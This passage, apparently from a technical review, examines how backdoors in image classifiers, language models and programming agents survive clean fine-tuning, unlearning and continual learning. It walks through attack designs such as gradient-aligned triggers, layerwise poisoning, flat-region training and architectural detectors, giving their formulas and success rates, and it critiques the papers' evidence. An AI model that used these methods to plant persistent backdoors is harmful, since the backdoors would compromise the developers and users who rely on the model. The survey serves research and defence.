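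Zhou's saving is much smaller than the recovery of the purified classifiers. The two settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result shows that earlier training doesn't automatically lead to dramatic relearning. Zhou also tracked how strongly the model favoured the right answer over its competitors, which is a finer measure than the ASR because it changes before the answer does. After feature-shift tuning, the CIFAR-10 networks had an ASR of 0.4% to 0.8%, about the same as clean networks, but the trigger may still have raised the probability of the attacker's class. Recording that probability would show whether it did.

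### Retraining without the unwanted material

The evidence for a trace is stronger when the retraining data don't contain what the model is supposed to have forgotten. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, a study of unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Several methods lowered accuracy on those pictures to about 50%, close to that of a network trained from scratch without them. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on the other training images then brought it back to nearly 100%, while the network trained from scratch did not improve. The information must therefore have come from the unlearned model's weights.

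The equivalent for a backdoor is that it returns after clean training alone, as with the hidden phrase in the Llama models. This is more worrying than a return that requires poisoned images, because a developer could cause it by accident.

Another approach is to retrain on one part of the forgotten material and test another. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the retraining data give no direct information about the test questions. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a language model on two of five topics it had unlearned. The model answered only 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 retraining steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. This kind of test is harder to arrange for a simple backdoor, because one poisoned example contains the whole rule that links trigger to output. It could work for a backdoor with a broad effect. If the trigger causes many kinds of harmful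 action, for example, researchers could retrain on some kinds and test the rest.

### How far the weights moved, and which ones

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that networks resisted relearning best after treatments that moved their weights far from the original values, including one that added random noise to every weight and then fine-tuned. The most resistant networks had the lowest accuracy on test images. The distance the weights moved predicted resistance better than linear mode connectivity did. One method, designed to raise the loss along the straight line between the original and treated weights, created a larger barrier than the others but moved the weights relatively little, and its networks resisted relearning less well than those from the two methods that moved the weights furthest. This weakens the case for judging a purified model by its error barrier alone.

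In language models, distance was a poor guide. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared it with a score that depends on which weights changed:

score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

Here D is the squared change in each weight, F measures how much each weight matters for the forgotten material, R does the same for the material to keep, and cos is the cosine similarity. The score is high when the changes are concentrated in weights that matter mainly for the forgotten material. Across 30 treated Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount relearned, compared with −0.36 for distance. A value of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less relearning. Chen and colleagues left out models that the treatment had wrecked, which can be far from the original without having unlearned anything selectively.

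Chen and colleagues' explanation follows the two-weight model, in which retraining can't rebuild a weight whose input is inactive on the retraining data. If a defender removed exactly the weights that respond to a trigger, later clean training wouldn't restore the backdoor. However, a poisoned example activates those inputs again, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens when the retraining data include the forgotten material. Min and colleagues' test is harder to pass because it always includes some poisoned examples.

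### When slow relearning misleads

A network can also pass a relearning test because it is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, and some recovered little because the unlearning had already ruined their general abilities. Similarly, Zhou discarded one training recipe because it had pushed every version of the model down to chance.

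The format of the retraining data also matters. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that relearning usually took fewer samples when they had the same format as the data used for unlearning, even if the information was the same. A tester who guesses the wrong format could pass a model that still has its backdoor. Results also vary between data sets. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a class of handwritten digits relearned it more slowly than a generator trained without it, but every generator that had unlearned part of a set of celebrity faces relearned those faces faster.

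Even a clear advantage in relearning doesn't show where in the network the trace is. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a method for locating it in speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. The researchers swapped groups of layers between these models and models that had learned only the second language, then retrained both on the first. If the advantage moves with certain layers, the trace is probably in them. Swapping layers between a purified network and one that never had a backdoor would extend the method to backdoors.

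### Relearning tests on language models

Most relearning tests on language models concern unlearned knowledge, and they give good reason to distrust a score of zero. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Yi-6B scored 78.9 before unlearning and 0 after it. Rewording the prompts, jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and rounding the weights to lower precision left the score at or below 0.03, but retraining restored it to 78.2. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples could also bring back unlearned deceptive behaviour.

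A model that gives the same answers as a clean model may still contain the backdoor. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained small language models to imitate a teacher that had never learned a certain skill. Some students started from random weights and others from a model that already had the skill. Zhou notes that the students that started with the skill recovered it faster than the teacher could learn it, even though their behaviour had matched the teacher's. Models can evidently behave alike on ordinary prompts while their weights differ considerably.

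Tests on actual backdoors are rarer. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* includes one on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 10 to 500 poisoned samples. Models treated with fine-pruning or CLP, another pruning method, regained a high attack success rate after as few as 50 samples. The model treated by removing the backdoor's directions from the weights regained it much more slowly, and the researchers conclude that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. The slower return favours their method over pruning. But they compared the treated models only with each other and with an untreated backdoored model, and testing the "from scratch" claim would require a model that never had the backdoor.

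## How are backdoors designed to survive later training?

An attacker who supplies a model can't change it after release, but can try beforehand to make its backdoor survive the developer's training. Attackers have tried to make clean training reinforce the backdoor, to store it in weights that fine-tuning hardly changes, to place the model in a region of weights where the backdoor loss stays low, and to build the backdoor into the network's architecture rather than its weights.

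### Penalising gradients that conflict

Ideally, the attacker would choose weights whose backdoor loss will be low after the developer's fine-tuning. Solving that problem directly would mean running the whole fine-tuning for every candidate set of weights, with data and settings the attacker may not know. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* describes a cheaper method, RIPPLe, that looks only one step ahead. It minimises

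L_b + λ · max(0, −g_b · g_c)

where L_b is the backdoor loss, g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor and clean losses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two gradients agree or are perpendicular, and it grows when a clean training step would raise the backdoor loss.

The attacker must control the weights that the developer downloads and needs some data for the developer's task or a similar one. The researchers tested both cases on BERT, a text model that developers formerly fine-tuned for narrow tasks. The developer's task was to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The attacker had either the same sentences or longer reviews from IMDb, Yelp or Amazon, and didn't know the developer's learning rate or optimiser.

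One technique relies on rare trigger words. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word, called its embedding, and fine-tuning barely changes the embedding of a word that rarely appears in the data. Before poisoning the model, the attacker replaces the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of words that suggest the wanted label, such as "great" for a positive review.

At the usual learning rate of 0.00002, nearly every version kept an attack success rate (ASR) of about 100%, including plain poisoning with no protection, so the methods hardly differ at that setting. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning at 0.00005 with smaller batches. The researchers counted only sentences that didn't already have the attacker's label, and a clean model gave that label to 6.3% of them.

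| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | With gradient penalty | With penalty and replaced embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
| IMDb reviews | 10.3% | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 25.5% | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 14.7% | 10.3% | 55.8% |

The penalty alone did worse than plain poisoning in two of the four cases, so it is unreliable when the attacker has to guess the clean gradient from other data. Combining the penalty with replaced embeddings did better, but much of the gain came from the embeddings. With Amazon reviews, replaced embeddings without the penalty reached 57.2%, slightly more than the combination.

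Most of the drop in attack success rate (ASR) came from the higher learning rate. Raising it alone cut the full method's ASR from 100% to 65.0%, while smaller batches, weight decay or a different optimiser had almost no effect. As a defence, the researchers suggest fine-tuning at a learning rate close to the point where training breaks down. In their tests, the higher rate and smaller batches lowered a clean model's accuracy by two points.

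Spam filters were harder to backdoor. With the developer's own data and the usual learning rate, the full method had an attack success rate of 57.8%, compared with 0.4% when the penalty was used without replacing embeddings. Plain poisoning reached 97.1% but damaged the filter so badly that no developer would have kept it.

### Choosing a trigger that clean training reinforces

Cui and colleagues adjust the trigger to make the gradients agree. Their attack, P-Trojan, searches for the trigger tokens that maximise

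cos(G_b, G_c)

where G_b and G_c are the average gradients of the backdoor and clean losses with respect to the output of the model's last layer. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers compare gradients at the last layer because comparisons across billions of weights become uninformative. (Their algorithm listing uses gradients of the weights instead, so it is unclear which version produced the results.) The attacker then poisons the model by ordinary fine-tuning on clean and triggered examples.

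P-Trojan requires control of the model before release and clean data for one task. The attacker doesn't need to know what the developer will train on later. Cui and colleagues support this with an upper limit on the backdoor loss after the weights θ change by an amount δ:

L_b(θ + δ) ≤ L_b(θ) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG · cos(G_b, G_c)

Here Δ is the largest distance the weights can move, β limits how sharply the loss curves, G limits the length of the two gradients, and υ links changes in the weights to changes in the last layer's output. The Δ² term is the damage from curvature, and the last term is the benefit from the gradients' alignment. The benefit outweighs the damage as long as Δ is below 2υG · cos(G_b, G_c)/β. Raising the cosine from 0.2 to 0.6 would triple this limit.

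However, the proof has a gap because it uses G, an upper limit on gradient length, in the term that lowers the loss. That term needs a lower limit, since shorter gradients lower the loss less. A well-installed backdoor has a gradient near zero, so clean training barely lowers its loss. Yet the formula implies that a small clean step could push the loss of a nearly perfect backdoor below zero, which is impossible for the loss used here.

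The derivation also treats fine-tuning as a single step along the clean gradient, but real fine-tuning takes many steps, and both gradients change along the way. They also change before release, because the attacker chooses the trigger on the original model and then alters the model's weights by poisoning it. The proof doesn't guarantee that the gradients stay aligned after the poisoning. The argument is a reasonable motivation for the method, but evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

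### How well P-Trojan lasted

In the most direct comparison, Cui and colleagues tested P-Trojan and a rare-word trigger of the same length in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients was 0.20 for the rare words and 0.60 for P-Trojan. Both backdoors began with an ASR of 100%. After clean fine-tuning on the poisoned task, judging film reviews, ASR fell to 70% for the rare words and stayed at 100% for P-Trojan. Two triggers are too few to show how persistence changes with the cosine, but the trigger with the higher cosine persisted better, as predicted.

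The researchers also tested a trigger optimised only to lower the backdoor loss, and a backdoor written into the weights by direct editing. The table gives the ASR at release and after clean fine-tuning on the same task.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-word trigger | 100% → 70% | 87% → 4% | 46% → 0% |
| Loss-optimised trigger | 100% → 91% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 4% |
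| Weight editing | 69% → 48% | 49% → 53% | 53% → 54% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The loss-optimised trigger is the most useful comparison. It also came from a search over tokens and worked perfectly at release in all three models, but later training almost eliminated its effect in the largest one. Evidently, optimising the trigger and making the backdoor strong at release are not enough to make it last.

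The researchers then fine-tuned the models on mathematics and programming problems. Afterwards, P-Trojan's attack success rate was 99% or 100%, compared with 15% to 29% for the loss-optimised trigger. But in the two larger models, this training included clean film-review examples, and without them P-Trojan's rate fell to 67% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The backdoor also survived when the researchers poisoned a mathematics task instead, and when the developer later trained on a finer-grained version of the film-review task.

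Clean fine-tuning on the poisoned task may be closer to the best case than the worst for an attacker using P-Trojan, because the attacker aligned the trigger with that task's gradients. Cui and colleagues describe it as the worst case, but the fall to 67% suggests that unrelated training is harder for the backdoor to survive.

The poisoning was also heavy, with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000, and each stage of fine-tuning lasted only three epochs. The backdoor may also have reduced the model's ability. After all the fine-tuning, the poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a clean one, although reversing the order of the training stages raised the poisoned model's score to about 58%. Above all, these models are tiny by current standards, so the experiments don't show whether P-Trojan would last as well in a 70-billion-parameter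 model.

### The same idea in programming agents

Zhan and colleagues tested gradient alignment in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters by comparing versions of a backdoored programming agent that differed mainly in one property at a time. The attack success rate (ASR) after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was higher when the backdoor was stronger at release, meaning it had a lower backdoor loss, and when the backdoor and clean gradients agreed better. This test is more informative than a comparison of two triggers, though the researchers could hold the other property only approximately constant.

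The PersistBD method improves both properties by training the backdoored model further before release, without changing the trigger. It uses LoRA, which adds small low-rank matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The attacker must control the released weights and know the agent's type of work and software framework, but has no access to the developer's training data. In the experiments, the attacker and the developer used different tasks from the same public collection, some from the same software projects, so the attacker's data closely resembled the developer's.

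When the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work, the ASR after SFT rose from 8% to 21% in the 3-billion-parameter model, from 20% to 74% in the 7-billion one and from 7% to 37% in the 30-billion one. Reinforcement learning then changed each of these rates by no more than two percentage points. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point, the ASR after SFT rose from 2% to 34% in the 7-billion model and from 6% to 34% in the 30-billion one, but reached only 1% in the 3-billion one.

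The refined backdoors still lost between a quarter and four-fifths of their initial success, while P-Trojan lost nothing in its main tests. This could be because the agents had much more to learn, SFT ran for 3,000 steps, and the attacker had to produce an exact command in the middle of a long task. After all training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 9% of test problems with either PersistBD or the ordinary backdoor. At release, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 5.3% with PersistBD, slightly fewer than the 6.7% with the ordinary backdoor.

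### Writing the backdoor into early layers

Fine-tuning a text classifier damages backdoors most in the layers near its output. An ordinary poisoning attack puts most of the backdoor there, because it calculates its loss from the last layer's output. The method in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* calculates the poisoning loss from every layer's output instead, so even the first layers learn to react to the trigger.

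Like RIPPLe, the method requires the attacker to control the released weights and have data for the same task or a similar one. The researchers again used BERT, and fine-tuned it for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the rate they had used for poisoning. On film-review sentences, the layerwise backdoor kept an ASR of 56.5%, compared with 18.0% for RIPPLe and 12.0% for plain poisoning. A clean model scored 8.9%, so the two older attacks had almost disappeared. When the researchers read predictions from each layer of the fine-tuned model, they found that the trigger still affected the lower layers and that its effect faded only in the top few.

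The comparison somewhat favors layerwise poisoning, because the researchers left out RIPPLe's replaced embeddings, which had provided much of RIPPLe's durability. They considered it unfair to compare their method with one that edits embeddings directly. The choice is reasonable for studying where a backdoor sits, but it leaves open whether layerwise poisoning beats the best earlier attack.

Results on other data were uneven. When the developer fine-tuned on full IMDb reviews and the attacker had only the short sentences, the layerwise backdoor reached an ASR of 15.0%, barely above the others. The reviews average 230 words, and a single trigger word may have too little influence on a text that long. Ten trigger words raised the ASR to 55.7%. When the attacker used one spam collection and the developer fine-tuned on another, the ASR fell to 2.4%, but with the collections swapped it was 79.2%.

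The approach would probably work less well if the developer continued pretraining or trained the whole model at a high learning rate, since either could change the early layers too.

### Keeping the backdoor in a flat region

As explained earlier, the curvature of the backdoor loss matters more than gradient agreement once a backdoor is fully trained. Liang and colleagues address both in BadCLIP++, an attack on models that learn to match images with captions. Their bound for one clean step with learning rate η is

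change in L_b ≤ −η (g_b · g_c) + ½ κ η² ‖g_c‖²

where κ is the greatest curvature of the backdoor loss along the step and ‖g_c‖ is the length of the clean gradient. The first term is the same as in the simple gradient argument, and the second allows for curvature. The backdoor loss can't rise if η is at most 2(g_b · g_c)/(κ‖g_c‖²). In the two-weight example where a clean step strengthened the backdoor, the overlap g_b · g_c was 0.66, ‖g_c‖² was 0.36 and κ is 2, so the guarantee holds for any step size up to about 1.8. Halving the curvature would double that limit.

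If the backdoor gradient is exactly zero, the safe step size is also zero, and the formula only limits how much the backdoor loss can rise. Only low curvature then protects the backdoor. The formula limits the backdoor loss for just one training step, although Liang and colleagues call their result a bound on the attack success rate (ASR).

BadCLIP++ aims to reduce both gradient conflict and curvature. The attacker designs an image trigger that gives all triggered images nearly the same internal representation, close to that of real images of the target class (bananas in most of the experiments). The researchers prove that the clean and backdoor gradients don't oppose each other when triggered images are much closer to the target class than the target class is to other classes. An attacker who also controls the training adds two penalties while the model learns the backdoor. One keeps triggered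 images and their captions close together, which by the researchers' analysis also lowers curvature. The other keeps weights that matter for ordinary inputs near their original values.

The theory assumes that the developer's step stays inside the flat region, and Liang and colleagues write that the two penalties enforce this. But the penalties apply only during the attacker's training, not during the developer's fine-tuning. The attacker can choose a starting point in a wide flat region, but the weights would stay there only if the developer took small steps.

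The attacker poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs. The researchers then applied ordinary fine-tuning on clean data and three defences that add further training objectives. The attack success rate was between 96.3% and 99.99% after each of the four treatments, compared with 17.1% to 93.9% for a BadNets patch. BadCLIP, an earlier attack by the same group, survived three of the treatments, but its success rate fell to 1.6% under CleanerCLIP, a defence that uses altered copies of the training data.

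The new attack's less conspicuous captions weakened the backdoor. With them alone, 38% of the initial attack success rate (ASR) survived CleanCLIP, one of the defences. As the other components were added one at a time, this share rose to 65% with the trigger's attraction to the target class, 72% with tighter clustering, and 82% with a better choice of images to poison. It reached 100% only with the penalty that keeps triggered images and captions together, which an attacker who can only poison someone else's training data can't use.

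The backdoor was less effective when the developer kept the image network fixed and trained a new classifier on top, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 87.4% on ImageNet and 47.8% on CIFAR-10. The backdoored weights did not change in these tests, so the drop in ASR must come from the new classifier, which had learned its own way of dividing images into classes. SafeCLIP, a method that trains cautiously on the poisoned data from the start, cut the ASR to 0.4% but left the model with 15% accuracy on ordinary images. These results contradict the claim in the paper's summary that the ASR was above 99.9% under nineteen defences.

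### Building the backdoor into the network's structure

Every design described so far stores the backdoor in weights, which sufficiently strong training can change. Bober-Irizar and colleagues instead place it in the architecture, the part of the program that defines how the layers connect. They add a path from the input image to a late layer, and a fixed calculation on that path detects the trigger. On ordinary images the calculation gives almost zero, and the network works as usual. When the trigger is present, it gives a very large number that overwhelms the rest of the network's activity.

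The detector has no trainable weights, so gradient descent cannot change it. In the two-weight model, this would be like replacing w2 with a constant 5 in the program. The developer could reset every weight to a random value and retrain from scratch without removing the constant.

The attack works only if the developer uses this modified architecture, for example by copying the model's code from a public project. Controlling the weights alone is not enough, because loading them into a trusted copy of the standard architecture removes the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to know the developer's data or training settings.

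The researchers tested the backdoor in VGG-11 under three conditions. The network as supplied had 80.2% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 10.0% on triggered ones, the level of random guessing. When the user fine-tuned a German traffic-sign classifier on Belgian signs, the backdoor lasted through many epochs, though the wrong class it forced sometimes changed. In the hardest test, the user discarded all the weights and trained from scratch to recognise twelve celebrities. Two weight-based backdoors disappeared, as expected, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy on triggered faces to chance. In one example, the network labelled every triggered face as Will Smith.

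This persistence depends on the detector not firing during clean training. An early version reacted to a white square and sometimes fired on ordinary white areas, causing errors. The detector itself stays fixed, but the developer's training can correct these errors by teaching the trainable layers around it to subtract its output. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that this could disable some of their designs, so they built a more selective detector.

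An automated search for backdoored architectures produced networks that did slightly worse on triggered images, but ordinary training unlearned the effect within a few epochs. The only exceptions needed triggers with pixel values that can't occur in a normal image.

The attack can cause errors but can't control which wrong answer the network gives, because the network treats all its output classes alike and the attacker doesn't know what the later weights will be. It also requires a direct connection from input to output, which a developer can find by inspecting the architecture. All the tests used small image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about language models, whose developers usually start from a few well-known architectures.

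## What happens to a backdoor when a model keeps learning new tasks?

Many models keep learning after release. A company might fine-tune the same language model on customer letters one month and on programming the next. Researchers call this continual learning when the aim is to add new tasks without losing the old ones. Unlike in most of the clean training described so far, the developer tries to preserve what the model learned earlier, and may accidentally preserve a backdoor along with it.

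### Replay and penalties

One of the two main approaches to reducing catastrophic forgetting is replay, which mixes old data into the new training. A-GEM, for example, stores some examples from earlier tasks, while deep generative replay (DGR) trains a second network to produce imitations of them.

Regularisation methods penalise changes that would damage old skills. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds up the changes in all the weights, counting important weights more heavily. It minimises

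L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

where L_new is the loss on the new task, θ_i* is the value of weight i after the old task, F_i measures how much that weight mattered for the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Learning without forgetting (LwF) protects the network's answers instead. It records what the old network predicts for the new task's inputs and trains the updated network to keep giving similar predictions. A developer can also freeze old weights entirely, or give each task its own module.

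The two-weight model shows how EWC affects a simple backdoor. In the version where clean inputs contain a faint trace of the trigger, the importance F is 1 for the ordinary weight w1 and 0.01 for the trigger weight w2. Suppose λ is 10 and a new task pulls both weights towards zero with a loss of ½(w1² + w2²). Each weight then keeps a fraction λF/(1 + λF) of its old value, which is 91% for w1 and 9% for w2. The penalty preserves most of the ordinary skill but little of the backdoor, because the clean data barely use w2. But if the developer measures importance on data in which 5% of the inputs contain the full trigger, F for w2 rises to about 0.06 and w2 keeps 37% of its value.

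*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how each type of method could preserve a backdoor. A penalty can hold in place the weights that carry the backdoor, a replay memory can keep retraining the model on poisoned examples, and a frozen module can carry a backdoor through every later task. Cui and colleagues call this a dilemma for users, since preserving a model's abilities can also preserve malicious behaviour. The experiments support this only for some backdoors.

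### Three ordinary backdoors that faded

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, first tested backdoors not designed to last. They trained a ResNet-18 on SplitCIFAR10, which divides the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five tasks of two classes each, and used LwF to limit forgetting. During the first task they installed one of three backdoors. One was BadNets, another used a trigger that varied from image to image, and the third was a clean-label attack, which leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct.

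At first the network labelled a picture of a dog containing the trigger as a cat. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the answer were centred on the trigger. As the network learned more tasks, the centre moved to the dog's face and the label changed to "dog". All three attacks failed on this picture after two or three new tasks with LwF, and after one to three with DGR.

The loss was probably less abrupt than a single picture suggests. The three attacks still had attack success rates (ASRs) of 73% to 75% under LwF when averaged over the whole sequence of tasks, though Guo and colleagues report a significant decline as the tasks went on. Clean accuracy averaged between 81% and 86%, about the same as without an attack. LwF therefore protected the ordinary skills much better than the backdoors, probably because the new task's images contain no trigger, so the old network's predictions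 on them hold little information about how it treats triggered images.

### Neurons that hardly move

To design a more durable attack, Guo and colleagues measured which parts of a network change during continual learning. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, regularisation methods, which penalise weight change, changed the weights less than replay methods did. By their measure, the overall change was 3.93 for EWC, a regularisation method, and 9.52 for A-GEM, a replay method.

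A layer's position did not reliably predict its stability. The last hidden layer changed most under EWC, but the earlier layers changed more under the other five methods. Hiding a backdoor in the first layers, which worked for text classifiers that developers fine-tuned once, might therefore fail in a network that learns a series of tasks.

Individual neurons changed more predictably. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 with A-GEM on the first SplitCIFAR10 task and picked the 200 neurons that mattered most for it, by an EWC-style importance measure. Over the next four tasks, the weights of these neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 random neurons. An appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what seems to be the same experiment, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the important neurons changed much less in both versions.

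The proposed explanation is that different tasks use mostly different neurons. The overlap between the neurons that any two tasks relied on was at most 6.4%. New tasks use neurons that earlier tasks left idle, and the neurons that earlier tasks depended on change little.

### A backdoor in the stable neurons

Guo and colleagues' main attack, the latent task backdoor, uses this pattern. The attacker controls the training of one task and cannot see the later tasks, which are all clean, so they cannot directly measure which neurons will stay stable. They use each neuron's importance for the current task as a substitute, and tie the response to the trigger to the most important neurons while keeping the clean loss low.

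Fine-pruning removes backdoors that sit in neurons that clean inputs leave inactive. In continual learning, new tasks take over inactive neurons, so a backdoor is more likely to survive in neurons that clean inputs activate.

A comparison of losses supports this explanation. Over 20 runs with A-GEM, the backdoor loss stayed low through all five tasks when the backdoor was in the important neurons, but rose sharply from the second task onwards when the backdoor was in random neurons. This is the study's most direct evidence that the backdoor's location matters, although it covers only one learning method and one set of images.

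The researchers then tried the attack on 36 combinations of six learning methods, two networks and three sets of images. They poisoned 5% of the first task's images with a small dark square in the corner. The attack success rate was at least 90% in 26 of the combinations and 82% in the worst. Regularisation and replay methods had similar averages, at 90.6% and 90.7% in the smaller network and 90.8% and 89.4% in the ResNet-18. A replay memory filled during the first task might contain poisoned images, but the regularisation methods keep no such memory, so the backdoor evidently doesn't need one to survive.

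The results on PermutedMNIST are more convincing than those on SplitCIFAR10. SplitCIFAR10 has two classes per task, so even a clean network would often give the attacker's label. PermutedMNIST has ten classes in each of its ten tasks, and the attack success rate was still between 85% and 93%.

One result on PermutedMNIST doesn't fit the idea that a backdoor lasts because the old skills last. DGR worked badly on this data, and the smaller network was only 22% accurate without any attack. With the backdoor installed, accuracy was 26% and the ASR was 91%, so the network had lost most of its ordinary skill but apparently kept the backdoor. Such a damaged network may also have given the attacker's label to many images without the trigger. Measuring how often it did so would settle the question.

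The attack also worked on text. The researchers added two layers to a pretrained BERT model and trained it on ten tasks of sorting messages by topic. The trigger, the name "Ray Lankford", was meant to make the model classify messages about hockey as baseball. The ASR averaged 93% and was 85% at the last task. Some of this success may not depend on the backdoor, because Lankford was a baseball player and his name is a legitimate reason to choose baseball.

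Guo and colleagues present a second attack, the blind task backdoor, with similar or higher success rates. It alters the code that calculates the loss and poisons some of the data in every task. Because the attacker keeps reinstalling the backdoor, its high success rate is little evidence of whether it would persist through clean training.

### Replay, freezing and plain fine-tuning in a language model

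Cui and colleagues compared ways of protecting old skills directly, using P-Trojan, whose trigger they choose so that clean training reinforces the backdoor. After the clean fine-tuning on film reviews described earlier, the backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B still had an ASR of 100% and classified the reviews with 94.3% accuracy. They then trained the model on mathematics and programming in three ways. Plain fine-tuning updated all the weights on the new data, replay did the same but added clean film reviews, and FREEZE kept part of the weights fixed.

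| Training on the new tasks | ASR | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 67% | 80.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| With replay of clean reviews | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| With frozen weights | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Plain fine-tuning weakened both the film-review skill and the backdoor, but it weakened the backdoor more. Replay and freezing protected both, but the model with replay was the worst at mathematics and the model with frozen weights could hardly program. The table has only one run per method on one small model, so the smaller differences in ability may be due to chance, but the drop in ASR from 100% to 67% is large.

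The persistence of over 99% claimed for P-Trojan in the paper's summary depends on this replay. For the two larger models, 2,000 clean film reviews made up more than a quarter of the training data. It is less clear whether the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was also trained with replay. According to the caption of the main results, the training on new tasks used replay, but the appendix limits replay to models above 1 billion parameters. If the appendix is right, the backdoor in the smallest model kept an ASR of 99% without replay, so fine-tuning alone does not always weaken the backdoor.

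Replay did not preserve the other backdoors. In LLaMA3.2-1B, the ASR of the loss-optimised trigger fell from 77% to 29% during training with replay, while accuracy on the old review task stayed at about 94%.

The difference fits the gradient argument, because replaying clean reviews should help only a backdoor whose gradient aligns with the gradient of those reviews, as P-Trojan's does. Freezing weights should be less selective because it preserves whatever they contain, but Cui and colleagues compared the three methods only on P-Trojan.

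### Up to 35 tasks on graphs

*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the longest sequences of tasks, poisoning only the first task in each and then training on up to 34 clean ones. It studies graph neural networks, which classify the items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. The trigger is a small cluster of extra nodes attached to the item. The paper's attack, also called BadGCL, adjusts the trigger so that its gradient resembles the clean gradient of the first task and its effect stays stable as it spreads through the graph.

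They compared BadGCL with eight ordinary graph backdoors and with their own graph adaptations of P-Trojan and of Guo and colleagues' latent task backdoor. They tested two conditions. In one, the network knows which task an item belongs to and chooses between that task's two classes. In the other, it must choose among all the classes it has learned so far, up to 70. The table gives the range of final ASRs over the data sets and learning methods in the main results.

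| Attack | Task known (2 classes) | Task unknown (40 to 70 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph backdoors | 47–69% | 3–7% |
| Latent task backdoor | 78–85% | 3–6% |
| P-Trojan | 85–91% | 58–68% |
| BadGCL | 97–99.9% | 95–99.9% |

The ordinary backdoors seem to survive much better when the network is told which task it faces. But with only two classes, an attack success rate near 50% may mean that nothing is left of them, as the results with more classes suggest. The latent task backdoor's success rate is well above 50% when the network is told the task and close to zero when it isn't, so its high success rates in Guo and colleagues' experiments may depend on that information.

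The study's comparison has two weaknesses. First, most of the rival attacks sharply reduced the networks' accuracy when the task was unknown. On one data set of scientific papers, accuracy fell from 78% without poisoning to between 14% and 19% for the ordinary backdoors and to 39% for the latent task backdoor. Poisoning a fraction of one task out of 35 should hardly do so much damage, so the adapted versions may have been badly tuned. Second, Li and colleagues search for a trigger that already pushes a clean network towards the attacker's label, so some of BadGCL's success might not depend on the poisoning. Testing the same trigger on a network that never had a backdoor would show how much.

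Their explanation for BadGCL's persistence starts from the gap between the two losses on the first task:

L_b = L_c + Φ

L_b is the backdoor loss, L_c is the clean loss and Φ is the difference between them. A method that prevents forgetting keeps L_c low. If the attacker can also keep Φ small, L_b stays low and the backdoor survives. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on how fast Φ can grow. This limit rises with the distance the weights move during later tasks, which they argue continual learning keeps small.

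That assumption is doubtful for replay. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, the replay method A-GEM let the weights change more than twice as much as EWC did. Yet BadGCL lasted as well under two replay methods as under a regularisation method. The shared gradient direction probably explains this better than the limit on how far the weights move. When Li and colleagues removed the part of the objective that makes the gradients similar, the backdoor persisted only weakly.

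They also repeated the poisoned task in a sequence of 20 tasks, in place of the 5th, 10th or 15th, and the ASR rose each time. They describe this as a harmless revisit that strengthens the backdoor, which would be the clearest case of the dilemma. However, they also write that they inserted "the poisoned first task". If its data still contained the trigger, the rise would only show that a second round of poisoning strengthens the backdoor.

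### Using forgetting against a backdoor

Cui and colleagues cite work in which a network forgets an old task less when the new one resembles it, while *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* cites work in which closer alignment between tasks causes more forgetting. Both can be true because similar tasks rely on the same weights. Learning one task helps the other if both require the same changes to those weights, and erases it if they require opposite changes.

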